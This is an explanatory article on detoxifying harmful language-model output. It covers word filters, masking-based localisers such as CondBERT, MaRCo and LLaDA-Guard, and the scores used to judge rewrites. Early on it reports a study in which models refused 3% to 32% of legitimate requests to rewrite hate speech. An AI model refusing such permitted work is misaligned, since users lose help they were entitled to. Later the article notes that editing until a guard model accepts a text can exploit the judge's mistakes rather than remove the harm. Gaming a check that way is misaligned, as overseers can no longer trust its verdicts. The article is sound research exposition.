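# Editing harmful language-model output: removing the harm, keeping the meaning, and showing what was changed

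## What editing harmful text means and where its two aims conflict

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic but keeps the rest of its meaning. Researchers use "toxic" to cover insults, swearing, slurs, threats and similar language. Research on the task developed around comments that people post online, but the same methods can also edit the output of a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and writes by doing so repeatedly. When an AI assistant produces an answer, software can change the harmful part before the user sees it and leave the rest alone.

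Editing harmful text aims to reduce the harm sufficiently and to keep the meaning that was never harmful. Park (2026) states both aims as requirements for a useful rewrite in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*. Residual harm is harm left in the text after the edit, typically because the edit removed a swear word but kept the attack. Over-modification is a change to harmless content, stance or tone that removing the harm did not require. An editor who tries hard to avoid one of these failures tends to cause the other, and some texts have no harmless version at all.

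### The alternatives to editing

A platform that finds a toxic comment can delete it, cover it with a warning or move it to the bottom of the page, as *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (2022) points out. These options are simpler than rewriting, but they act on the whole message, so readers lose any useful content along with the insult. The original argument for rewriting was that it avoids this loss. In *ParaDetox*, a collection of toxic sentences with neutral rewrites, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) observed that detecting toxicity leaves a moderator no response except deletion, and proposed keeping the useful content instead.

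An assistant can also refuse. In the training examples that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes, a refusal to a harmful request opens with a short statement that the assistant cannot help, followed by at least two sentences of reasons. Refusing avoids harmful content but leaves the user without an answer, which is a problem if the request was harmless. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that they refused between 3% and 32% of requests to rewrite hate speech in harmless terms, because the toxic input triggered their safety behaviour. An editing system built on such a model will sometimes refuse when it should edit.

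Developers can instead train the model not to produce harmful text, for instance by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards the ones with high scores. Training changes every later answer, whereas an edit changes one finished text and needs no access to the model that wrote it. The two methods overlap in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), where a language model rewrites its own toxic output and the pairs of original and rewrite become training material. A small fraction of the rewritten text was still toxic.

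### Comments, answers and training data

Editing applies to different kinds of text. *RUSSE-2022* (2022), the report on a Russian detoxification competition, lists suggesting a calmer version of a social-media post and moderating a chatbot's output as uses. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, also mention cleaning language models' training data. The author of a post can reject a suggested version, but a chatbot's answer has no such author, and its user relies on the content. Errors in edited training data can have wider effects because a model may learn from them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which edits training data, describes the same conflict between removing harm and preserving the text: aggressive methods can damage meaning or fluency, while cautious ones can leave subtle toxicity in place.

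Most of the evidence concerns comments. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in 15 languages whose toxic sentences came mostly from social networks. The ParaDetox sentences came from Reddit, Twitter and a dataset of online comments, and Logacheva and colleagues chose ones of 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) because those are easier to read and rewrite. An assistant's answer can run to several paragraphs, and the harm can lie in a procedure that spans them. Researchers do extend the methods to replies, and the project page *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* describes passing a reply through a detoxifier so that the user sees a neutral answer. But a good result on one-line comments is only weak evidence that a method will work on long answers.

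### The tools and the three scores

Editing systems use several kinds of model. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so it can propose replacements for an insult that software has blanked out. A toxicity classifier scores how toxic a text seems. A guard model classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe category includes politely worded help with something dangerous.

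The difference between a toxicity classifier and a guard model matters because so many studies have used the same classifier, Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017 and will keep it running until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw defines toxicity in terms of manners, as a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people are likely to leave the discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They report that it scores each text without its context, systematically misses implicit hate speech, and takes in only the first 501 characters. That limit hardly matters for a short comment, but an assistant's answer can exceed it within the first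 paragraph.

Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, such as turning a casual message into a formal letter. Most researchers treat detoxification as style transfer from toxic to neutral. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* that a rewrite has to preserve what was not toxic, whereas a model asked only to write something harmless can produce any harmless continuation.

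Evaluations therefore score whether the result is harmless, keeps the meaning, and is fluent. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) uses these three scores for a nine-language benchmark, under the names style transfer quality, content preservation and fluency. Two crude methods in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) show why one score is not enough. The first returns the input unchanged, so it keeps the meaning but removes none of the harm. The second retrieves the most similar non-toxic sentence from a collection, which is safe but probably means something else. The PAN competition multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the joint score zero.

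The meaning score usually measures how close the rewrite is to the whole original, including the harmful parts, so rightly removing a harmful claim can lower the score. Hallinan and colleagues say that BERTScore, the similarity measure they used, does not isolate the harmless content.

### From word filters to rewriting

The simplest method is the word filter, which deletes every word on a list of rude words. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* notes that no list is complete, that people coin new insults, and that sometimes the sentence makes no sense without the deleted word. According to Bhan and colleagues, researchers began in 2018 to train neural networks that write a new sentence while a toxicity classifier steers them. Methods that mask the toxic words and fill the gaps followed in 2020 and 2021. In 2022, *ParaDetox* supplied human rewrites of more than 12,000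 toxic sentences, so that a model could learn the task from examples. Hallinan and colleagues then extended masking and filling to subtler bias. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) gave a large model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction and sometimes a few examples instead of training it. Many of the teams at PAN 2025 worked in a similar way. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) still replaces words using a lexicon, for languages with little data.

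### Harmful wording and harmful propositions

Treating detoxification as style transfer assumes that the harm is in the style, which is often true. Harmful wording is an insult, swear word or other choice of words that an editor can remove without changing the claim. A harmful proposition is a claim, threat or instruction that is harmful however politely it is phrased. Three invented texts illustrate the difference.

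Example A is a rude but valid complaint about a late delivery: "Where is my damn parcel? You clowns promised it for Tuesday and it's Friday." Deleting "damn" and "clowns" removes the harm and keeps the complaint: "Where is my parcel? You promised it for Tuesday and it's Friday." "Preserve the intent" is sound advice here because it is reasonable to want the parcel and object to the delay.

Even in a case like A, rude words carry some meaning. El-Haj (2026) points out in *AraDetox* that offensive expressions often convey stance, criticism and emotion, so an editor cannot treat them all as meaningless. El-Haj had two large language models rewrite 10,500 Arabic social-media posts. A sentiment classifier rated 74% of the original posts as negative, against 54% of GPT-5's rewrites into Modern Standard Arabic. Part of that drop comes from removing the abusive wording, so the figures do not measure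 how much legitimate criticism was lost. A version of example A that thanked the shop for its efforts would clearly lose too much.

Example B is "Only an idiot would vote for this budget." One ParaDetox rewrite changes "this moron" to "this person" in a sentence asking why anyone would believe him, and the question still makes sense. The same swap in B gives "Only a person would vote for this budget", which is nonsense, so the editor has to decide what to keep. "Nobody should vote for this budget" keeps the opposition but drops the slight on the budget's supporters. "Only someone who can't count would vote for this budget" removes the rude word but keeps the slight. Which version preserves the intent depends on whether the writer was attacking the budget or its supporters, and the sentence fits both readings. Context matters too. *xList-Hate* (2026), a checklist for detecting hate speech,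 includes an item on whether the speaker endorses a hateful message or is quoting, reporting or condemning it. A newspaper that quotes B in a report on the debate is not insulting anybody, and softening the quotation would falsify it.

Example C is a courteous answer from an assistant that greets the user, recommends caution and then correctly explains how to do something that could get people hurt. A word filter would pass it unchanged because it contains no offensive words, and a toxicity classifier that looks for rudeness would have little to detect. "Preserve the intent" is wrong for C because the instructions themselves are the harm, and a faithful paraphrase is as dangerous as the original.

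Wrapping the instructions in warnings does not help either. The grading guide in *AfriGuard* (2026), which concerns safety and refusals in African languages, does not count a warning alone as a refusal, and it rates an answer that refuses and then helps anyway as unsafe. In the scoring guide of *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), detailed harmful instructions score between 0 and 0.10 on a scale up to 1. An answer with some harmful details and disclaimers scores 0.10 to 0.20, and a clear refusal with safe alternatives scores at least 0.95. These are rules that researchers wrote, not measurements of harm, but they rightly place the harm of C in its content.

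Standard instructions for detoxification do not always reflect the distinction. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) requires a model to remove threats, among many other things, and to preserve the original viewpoint and emotional tone. El-Haj's models had to remove threats and keep the target, stance and communicative intent. A model can meet both demands when it edits a rude complaint, but not when it edits a real threat, because a threat that keeps its target and intent is still a threat. An instruction to preserve the harmless meaning would work for all three examples, but somebody would have to decide which part of the meaning is harmless.

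The datasets mostly leave out texts that require this decision. Workers on ParaDetox could decline a sentence by ticking "Removing the offense will change the meaning", and Logacheva and colleagues preferred to leave out sentences that were offensive in content as well as form. The PAN 2025 task excluded implicit toxicity such as sarcasm and coded hate speech, according to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025). So a high score on these datasets is mainly evidence about texts like A, with less evidence about B and almost none about C.

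### Four outcomes, and concealment

If harm and harmless meaning are separate things, an edit can end in four ways.

| | Harmless meaning kept | Harmless meaning lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm gone** | Success: A without "damn" and "you clowns" | Safe but spoiled: A as a thank-you note (over-modification) |
| **Harm left** | Residual harm: B with "someone who can't count" for "an idiot" | Failure on both counts: C without its safety advice but with its instructions |

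Concealment is an edit that removes the visible signs of harm but leaves the harm, or one that hides from the reader that harm was there. An edit that removes only the signs belongs in the bottom row of the table. Such an edit can be worse than none, because a crude insult alerts readers and software, while both may miss a smoothly worded version of the same attack. The edited B is a minor example. If an assistant gives dangerous instructions in foul language, a detoxifier that cleans up the language produces example C, and a toxicity classifier may well score the result as an improvement.

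An edit can hide the fact that harm was there in any of the four cells, including the successful one. If a shop's software silently cleans every message like A, the manager gets an accurate list of late parcels but never learns how customers treat the staff. El-Haj counts the removal of important evidence of abuse among the risks of automatic detoxification. *DetoxLLM* (2024) discloses the harm by adding to each rewrite an explanation of why the original was toxic. It also adds a warning if the rewrite no longer means the same. Disclosure does not remove harm that is still in the text, and a reader who sees a note about removed swearing might even trust the remaining instructions more.

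## Finding the words that carry the harm

Localisation is the step of finding the words that carry the harm, so that the editor can change only those words. If the localiser misses an insult, the insult stays in the text as residual harm. If it marks a harmless word, the editor replaces something it should have kept.

*LaSEr-Edit* (2024) searches for toxic spans in language-model output by prompting for the smallest words or phrases that one would have to change or delete to make the text non-toxic. By this useful definition, a word carries the harm if the text would be harmless without it. Most localisers are designed to estimate something like this, which assumes that such words exist.

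### Word lists and word weights

The simplest localiser looks up each word in a list of rude words. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) uses lists for 15 languages, ranging from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian. The sizes reflect how much material people had compiled rather than how much they swear. In English, software can search for whole words, but Russian needs matching by word stem because endings change, and French needs rules for verb forms. Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so the software searches for any matching string of characters. A few very common swear words produced most of the matches, and much of each list rarely or never matched anything.

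El Attar and colleagues listed the words they had found in a prompt that told a language model to remove them. With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the average joint score on online comments from 0.33 to 0.41. The score for meaning rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but the score for harmlessness fell from 0.82 to 0.74, probably because a model given a list of words to remove concentrates on those and leaves other harm in place. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on both scores, presumably because it did so poorly without help. Some of the gain in meaning may come from an extra instruction in the prompt with the list, which also told the model to keep the meaning and style. The plain prompt only told it to detoxify the sentence.

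A list ignores context. The example list that El Attar and colleagues show includes "nazi", which can be an insult but also appears in histories of the 1930s. Lists still have an advantage over language models in some cases. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) tested localisers on text from a different source than the training data, and its error analysis suggested that lists caught more explicitly toxic words than language models did. The models also tended to mark the target of the abuse as part of the abuse. In example A, the rude complaint about a late parcel, they would mark "You clowns" instead of "clowns", and the edited complaint would no longer identify who had promised the delivery.

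Someone has to write a word list, but a simple classifier can learn one from labelled examples. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, did this for a system called CondBERT. They trained a logistic regression classifier to separate toxic sentences from neutral ones, using only which words each sentence contains. Training gives every word a weight, and the words with the highest weights are usually toxic. CondBERT uses the normalised weights as toxicity scores and marks every word whose score exceeds a threshold:

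threshold = max(0.2, half of the highest word score in the sentence)

The threshold adapts to each sentence so that the system does not mark too many words in one and none in the next. For example, using invented scores, if the worst word in a sentence scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.45, and a milder insult that scores 0.4 stays in the text. If the worst word scores 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and the system masks the same insult. Whether CondBERT removes a mild insult therefore depends on the score of the worst word in the sentence.

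The weights do not depend on context. Hallinan and colleagues give one example in which CondBERT left an ableist slur in place, and another in which it left a racist allusion to slavery made up entirely of ordinary words. No fixed weight for an ordinary word would be right in both the allusion and an innocent sentence.

### Hiding one word at a time

Leave-one-out masking takes context into account by testing each word in its sentence. The software scores the whole text with a toxicity classifier, hides one word, scores the text again, and records the fall:

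importance of word i = score of the full text − score with word i hidden

It then restores the word and moves on to the next one. Here is the method applied to example B, "Only an idiot would vote for this budget," with invented scores.

| Hidden word | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | |
| "idiot" | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| "Only" | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| "vote" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "budget" | 0.89 | 0.01 |

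"Idiot" stands out, and an editor would mask only that word. The method needs no word list, and it could in principle give the same word high importance in an insult and low importance in a quotation, if the classifier can tell the two apart.

Suppose the classifier scores "Nobody here would notice if you never came back" at 0.70. Hiding "never" lowers the score to 0.61, hiding "Nobody" to 0.62, and hiding "notice" to 0.64. The largest fall is only 0.09 because the hostility comes from the combination of words, so removing any one word won't make the sentence harmless. Some word always ranks first, however, and software that masks it without checking the size of the fall will edit this sentence badly. It might produce "Nobody here would notice if you suddenly came back", which is still a slight.

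Hiding a harmful word may also barely lower the score because another harmful word remains. If "What a stupid, idiotic answer" scores 0.92, hiding "stupid" might leave 0.90 and hiding "idiotic" 0.89, while hiding both leaves 0.12. Leave-one-out misses this because it hides only one word at a time. Overconfident classifiers create a similar problem because their scores bunch up near 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks small even when the odds that the text is toxic have dropped by a factor of about ten.

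### Hiding words until the verdict changes

Greedy masking handles the two insults by repeating the procedure. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) hid each word in turn and kept the masked sentence with the lowest probability of being toxic. They repeated this on the kept sentence until the probability fell below 0.25. On the invented scores above, the first round would hide "idiotic" and the second "stupid", and the procedure would stop at 0.12. The method is greedy because it makes the best single choice in each round and never revisits earlier choices, so it may hide more words than necessary.

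Greedy masking could continue until little remained of "Nobody here would notice if you never came back". Wang and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each masked sentence with the original and discarding the case if the similarity began to fall. They could discard difficult cases because they only wanted pairs of toxic and masked sentences to calculate how a language model represents toxicity internally, whereas a moderation system has to handle every text. They also never filled the gaps, so their work provides no evidence about the quality of edited sentences.

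Their examples show the procedure choosing masks both well and badly. In "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think" it hides "idiot", as it should. In "another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer" it hides "stupid" and "hateful" but leaves "clueless", presumably because the score was already under the threshold of 0.25. The researchers chose that threshold, which sets how much harm may remain. In a third example, the procedure hides "liar" in a sentence that calls a politician a liar. The word is an insult, but it is also the whole accusation, so a reader of the masked sentence can't tell what the politician is accused of.

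### Sharing out the classifier's verdict

Leave-one-out is one of several methods that explain a classifier's verdict on a text by estimating how much each word contributed to it. Bhan and colleagues call these methods local feature importance and use them to find the words to edit. XDetox, a detoxification system from 2024, likewise chooses what to mask using token-level attributions, which are estimates of this kind for each token. These methods are attractive because a modern classifier, such as one built on BERT, a widely used masked language model, processes each word in context. They could therefore help find forms of toxicity that no list of toxic words contains.

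These methods explain the classifier's decision, which may not match the harm. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that often misjudges texts gives unreliable explanations. If a classifier has learned to react to the word "gay", an accurate attribution will identify that word as the cause, and an editor that relies on the attribution will delete it. A 2021 competition on human-marked spans gives some idea of the general error compared with human judgement. The best of 91 teams reached an F1 score (a combined measure of wrongly marked and missed text) of 70.83%, according to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023).

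### Disagreement between an expert and an anti-expert

Hallinan and colleagues' system, MaRCo, chooses which words to mask without a toxicity classifier. They trained two copies of a language model called BART, one (the expert) on a million non-toxic comments and the other (the anti-expert) on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. MaRCo hides each word in a sentence in turn and has both models predict what belongs there. If their predictions differ strongly, the word in that position may carry harm.

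Each prediction is a list of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. Call the expert's list P⁺ and the anti-expert's P⁻. The distance between them at position i is

dᵢ = ½ D(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ D(P⁻‖P⁺)

where D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all words of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ. (Hallinan and colleagues call dᵢ the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is this simpler average.) MaRCo divides every distance by the sentence's mean distance and masks the positions above a chosen threshold.

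Suppose only two words could fill the gap in "Only an ___ would vote for this budget". The expert gives "optimist" a probability of 0.9 and "idiot" 0.1, and the anti-expert gives the reverse. The distance between the two distributions is about 1.76. For "budget", the expert might split its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two harmless words and the anti-expert 0.5 to 0.5, for a distance of about 0.02. MaRCo would mask the word in the gap and keep "budget".

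The software hides the original word, so that word doesn't affect this calculation. If the sentence had read "Only an optimist would vote for this budget", the two models would be given the same gap and their predictions would differ just as much. MaRCo therefore finds places where an insult would fit, whether or not there is one, and a localiser of this kind will mark some harmless words. MaRCo relies on its replacement step to put those words back.

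MaRCo can detect harm in text that has no rude words. It masked "cotton" in the racist allusion that CondBERT left unchanged. Both systems learned from the same collection of overtly toxic comments, so Hallinan and colleagues attribute the difference to MaRCo's use of language models. That is plausible, but one correct mask does not show how often MaRCo masks the right word.

### LLaDA-Guard

The localisers so far come from research on rude comments, whereas guard models also classify polite requests. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presented LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that can also find the words behind its classification and replace them.

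Most guard models read a conversation and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard reverses the direction. It assumes each label in turn, estimates how probable the text would be under that label, and compares the two:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means the text is more probable under the label "unsafe" than under "safe", so the verdict is unsafe. When the text is an assistant's answer, both probabilities also depend on the user's prompt. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score s into the probability that the text is unsafe.

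LLaDA-Guard cannot calculate the probability of a whole text directly. The model underneath, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a masked diffusion language model, which means that it writes by filling in hidden tokens in any order and uses the visible text on both sides. Lek and colleagues therefore estimate the probability by hiding random parts of the text and checking how well the model restores them:

log p(text | label) ≈ average over K rounds of (n/m) × sum of log p(hidden token | visible text, label)

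Here n is the number of tokens in the text and m is the number hidden in that round. The factor n/m scales the result up from the hidden tokens to the whole text. By default, the software hides 15% of the tokens and uses three rounds for each label.

For example, if a prompt has 20 tokens and a single round hides three of them, the log-probabilities of those three might add up to −6.0 under "unsafe" and −6.45 under "safe". Multiplying by 20/3 gives −40 and −43, so the score is 3 and the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.95. Each estimate approximates a lower bound on the log-probability, so the score is a difference between two approximations. Lek and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 labelled prompts and prompt–answer pairs, both to separate the two labels and to give each text a high probability under its correct label.

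The software locates harmful words by leave-one-out masking with the new score, s. It hides one token at a time, recalculates s, and ranks the tokens by how far s falls. Unlike a probability, s does not flatten out near 1, so the scores should bunch together less than those of an overconfident classifier. The method is slower, because each score takes six reconstructions with the default settings. Ranking the tokens of a 20-token prompt would take 126.

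The rewriting procedure then has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens by how much each one contributes to the unsafe score.
2. Mask the highest-ranked tokens.
3. Let LLaDA-Guard fill the gaps with the label set to "safe".
4. Show the result to another guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B. Stop if it accepts the text or if the budget for masking has run out; otherwise mask more.

### What the 60.7% means

Lek and colleagues report an average conversion-to-safe rate of 60.7% at the largest budget they tested. This rate is the share of unsafe prompts that Qwen3Guard accepted after editing. It was 99.0% on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, 55.0% on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with an AI system, and 17.0% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. These three figures average 57.0%, not 60.7%. The averages for the other 13 localisers in the comparison match their per-dataset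 results, so one of the published numbers for this localiser is probably wrong.

Lek and colleagues don't explain the gap between datasets. The replacement budget may contribute, since a few replacements can transform a one-line prompt but hardly change a long one. The judge, Qwen3Guard 8B, may also contribute. Its F1 score as a classifier is about 91 out of 100 on XSTest but only about 69 and 68 on the other two datasets, so its verdicts are least reliable where the conversion rates are low.

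The comparison supports leave-one-out as a way of choosing words. An alternative localiser that needs less compute ranks tokens by attention, which measures how much the model drew on each token when it produced its verdict. The tokens with the most attention need not be the ones that determined the verdict. With LLaDA-Guard doing the ranking both times, leave-one-out converted 37.6% of prompts at the smallest budget, and attention converted 21.3%. At the largest budget the lead shrank to 60.7% against 53.0%, or to four points if 57.0% is the correct average.

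The conversion rate has serious gaps as a measure of editing, though. The procedure keeps editing until the judge accepts the text, which favours edits that exploit the judge's mistakes as well as edits that remove harm. Lek and colleagues report no human evaluation of which happened. They also report no measure of whether the edits preserve meaning, so a system that replaced every prompt with a question about the weather could score close to 100%.

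Their own example shows that this matters. Editing changes a request to "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into one for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe". The new prompt is grammatical but has a different subject. The person who typed the original might have been planning a novel, and Lek and colleagues present localisation as useful when a user reports that a refusal was wrong. An assistant given the edited prompt would answer a question the user hadn't asked, whereas after a refusal the user would at least know that something had gone wrong.

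LLaDA-Guard edited only prompts in this experiment. One could apply the same procedure to answers, which it can also score, but the 60.7% doesn't measure how well that would work. Lek and colleagues call the rewriting experiment a proof of concept, which is fair, since it shows that a guard model can find words whose replacement changes another guard model's verdict.

### Identity terms, unusual spellings and harm without marked words

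Toxic comments often mention minorities, so classifiers learn to treat the names of those groups as signs of toxicity. Wang and colleagues expected this to distort their masks, so they used a classifier whose training data balanced toxic mentions of such groups with harmless ones. Without such a correction, a localiser may delete "Muslim" from "my Muslim neighbour fixed the fence", which removes no harm and erases the neighbour's identity from the sentence. Hallinan and colleagues warn that detoxification can diminish the speech of marginalised groups.

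A rule that protects identity terms would not solve the problem, because these terms sometimes do carry the harm. In one of Hallinan and colleagues' examples, a speaker hates living somewhere because there are so many black people around. MaRCo deletes "black", which leaves a complaint about crowds. "Black" is the right word to find by the definition in *LaSEr-Edit*, but deleting it conceals the speaker's objection to the neighbours' race and attributes to the speaker a complaint they never made.

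Guard models can make a similar mistake with harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues found that LLaDA-Guard judged 88% of such prompts correctly and WildGuard, another guard model, 77%. An editor that acted on these verdicts would needlessly rewrite about one in eight of the prompts with LLaDA-Guard and almost one in four with WildGuard.

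Unusual spellings cause the opposite error, because a list that contains "idiot" does not match "idi0t". These spellings are often not deliberate disguises. Hinglish is Hindi written in Latin letters, and El Attar and colleagues note that its toxic expressions may not match the list because spelling varies. Naming the listed words raised GPT-4.1-mini's joint score for Hinglish only from 0.08 to 0.11. A classifier that reads pieces of words may still recognise an odd spelling, but leave-one-out can then fail because it hides only one piece and the remaining pieces keep the score high. Hiding the whole word avoids this.

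Some harmful texts contain no identifiable harmful words. *ToxCCIn* (2021) builds its localiser on the assumption that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span. That is a reasonable minimum, but a post can be much more toxic than any span in it, and *ToxCCIn* acknowledges that sarcasm and metaphor often leave no identifiable toxic span. An assistant's answer can also be harmful because of the question it answers. If a user asks whether everyone from a certain town is a thief and the model replies "Yes, all of them", the reply contains no offensive word. *LaSEr-Edit* instructs its localiser to analyse only the model's continuation, so it could miss this kind of harm.

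Example C, the courteous answer with dangerous instructions, is hard for all of these methods, not only those that look for rudeness. A guard model such as LLaDA-Guard could recognise the answer as unsafe, but it would still have to rank the words, and the harm may lie in a sequence of steps described entirely in ordinary words.

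## Replacing the masked words

Once an editor has masked the words that seem to make a sentence harmful, a language model fills the gaps. This method assumes that the rest of the sentence can stay, so it suits harmful wording much better than harmful claims. The best-known systems date from 2021 and 2022, and researchers tested them on text written by people, not by models. Newer methods have mostly overtaken these systems, but the older ones change a few words at a time, which makes it easy to see why a replacement goes wrong.

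### CondBERT

CondBERT, which Dale and colleagues presented in 2021, replaces toxic words with inoffensive synonyms. After masking the words with high toxicity weights, it takes three steps:

1. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
2. CondBERT re-ranks the candidates, favouring words that resemble the original and penalising toxic ones.
3. It inserts the best candidate, which can be several words long.

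The second step is necessary because the most likely replacement is often another insult. BERT learned to restore missing words in ordinary text, so it ranks words by how often they appear in similar contexts. People usually write sentences like "Only an ___ would vote for this budget" to insult the voters, so a word like "idiot" still ranks high after the original insult is masked.

*Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* describes a Russian version of CondBERT that discourages toxic replacements by lowering each candidate's probability according to its toxicity weight. The weight comes from the same classifier that chose the masks. One variant also uses a BERT model trained further on comments labelled toxic or neutral, so that it can predict words for the neutral label. If the classifier never learned that a word is an insult, CondBERT won't mask it or penalise it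 as a replacement.

The Russian version can fill one gap with several words. It builds phrases word by word and scores each phrase by the harmonic mean of its words' probabilities. Suppose "optimist" has a probability of 0.10, and the two words of "uninformed person" have 0.20 and 0.30. Multiplying those two would give 0.06, so the single word would score higher because it is shorter. The harmonic mean is 2 / (1/0.20 + 1/0.30) = 0.24, so the phrase scores higher. A phrase with one very unlikely word still scores low, since probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02 have a harmonic mean of only 0.04.

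### MaRCo

MaRCo's expert and anti-expert, which choose the masks by their disagreement, also steer the replacement. A third model, an ordinary copy of BART, writes the new sentence from left to right. Hallinan and colleagues give the three models different inputs:

- The base model receives the original sentence with nothing masked, so it tends to copy it.
- The expert receives the masked sentence and scores words by how well they fit harmless text.
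- The anti-expert receives the same masked sentence and scores words by how well they fit toxic text.

All three also receive the part of the new sentence that MaRCo has already written. Each model then gives every word in the vocabulary a score for the next position, and MaRCo combines them:

P(next word) = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the last two count. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing by the sum. Adding scores in an exponent amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula is equivalent to

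P(next word) ∝ P_base × (P⁺)^α₁ ÷ (P⁻)^α₂

This is why Hallinan and colleagues call it a product of experts. A word scores high if the base model and the expert both assign it a high probability and the anti-expert does not.

The next table applies the formula to three candidate words for the gap in example B, "Only an idiot would vote for this budget". The scores are invented, and both weights are set to 2.

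| Candidate | Base z | Expert z⁺ | Anti-expert z⁻ | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 + 0 − 6 = −1 | under 1% |
| "amateur" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 5% |
| "optimist" | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 6 − 2 = 5 | 95% |

On its own, the base model would have copied "idiot" with a probability of 94%. But the other two models' probabilities for that word differ enough to outweigh the base model's, so MaRCo produces "Only an optimist would vote for this budget".

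The same arithmetic also restores harmless words. If the original had said "optimist", MaRCo would have masked it too, but the base model would now score "optimist" at 5 and "idiot" at 1. With the other scores unchanged, the totals would be 9 and −5, so "optimist" would be restored. Masking a word by mistake therefore does little harm to MaRCo's output, whereas CondBERT changes every word it masks unless the original happens to rank first.

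For one dataset, Hallinan and colleagues list a weight of 1.5 for the expert and 4.25 for the anti-expert, but the two may have been swapped. With these weights, if both models gave a word the same high score, the formula would subtract far more than it added, and MaRCo would have trouble copying ordinary words. Its published rewrites copy them without difficulty.

### How well MaRCo did on subtle toxicity

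Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three English datasets that contain a lot of toxicity without swear words. The first test set contained 298 offending quotations from Microaggressions.com, a blog where people post biased remarks they have encountered. The second contained 114 posts from a Reddit forum on the same subject, taken from a collection called Social Bias Frames. The third contained 2,011 texts from DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that annotators wrote so that a classifier would miss it. None of the texts was longer than 44 words.

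The table shows the automatic results on the test sets. Toxicity is the average score from Perspective API. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Dataset | System | Toxicity | BERTScore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions | Original | 0.272 | – | 70 |
| | CondBERT | 0.148 | 0.964 | 89 |
| | MaRCo | 0.141 | 0.954 | 39 |
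| Social Bias Frames | Original | 0.344 | – | 89 |
| | CondBERT | 0.190 | 0.961 | 131 |
| | MaRCo | 0.186 | 0.946 | 49 |
| DynaHate | Original | 0.578 | – | 220 |
| | CondBERT | 0.293 | 0.950 | 200 |
| | MaRCo | 0.277 | 0.936 | 129 |

MaRCo has the lowest toxicity each time, but its lead over CondBERT is tiny. Perspective API scores the original microaggressions at only 0.272, so it barely detects the harm that MaRCo is supposed to remove, and a fall to 0.141 is weak evidence that the harm is gone. The comparison also favours MaRCo, because Hallinan and colleagues tried 648 combinations of settings for it on each of the two smaller datasets, but only two values of a single setting for CondBERT.

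The human comparison is better evidence. For 75 sentences from each validation and test set, three workers looked at each pair of rewrites and chose the less toxic one. They chose MaRCo 2.2 times as often as CondBERT, and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi, a system that paraphrases the whole sentence. They flagged 9.3% of MaRCo's rewrites as ungrammatical and 9.7% of CondBERT's, so the large gap in perplexity made almost no difference to readers. But the workers judged only toxicity and grammar, so a rewrite could win even if it lost the original meaning.

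### How replacements fail

A milder synonym can still be an insult. If the expert in the worked example had scored "optimist" at 1 instead of 3, that word's total would have fallen to 1, and "amateur" would have been the most likely replacement, with a probability of about 71%. "Only an amateur would vote for this budget" still belittles the people who support it. The anti-expert was trained on overtly toxic comments, so it is unlikely to score a mild insult much higher than the expert does, and the formula therefore doesn't filter the insult out.

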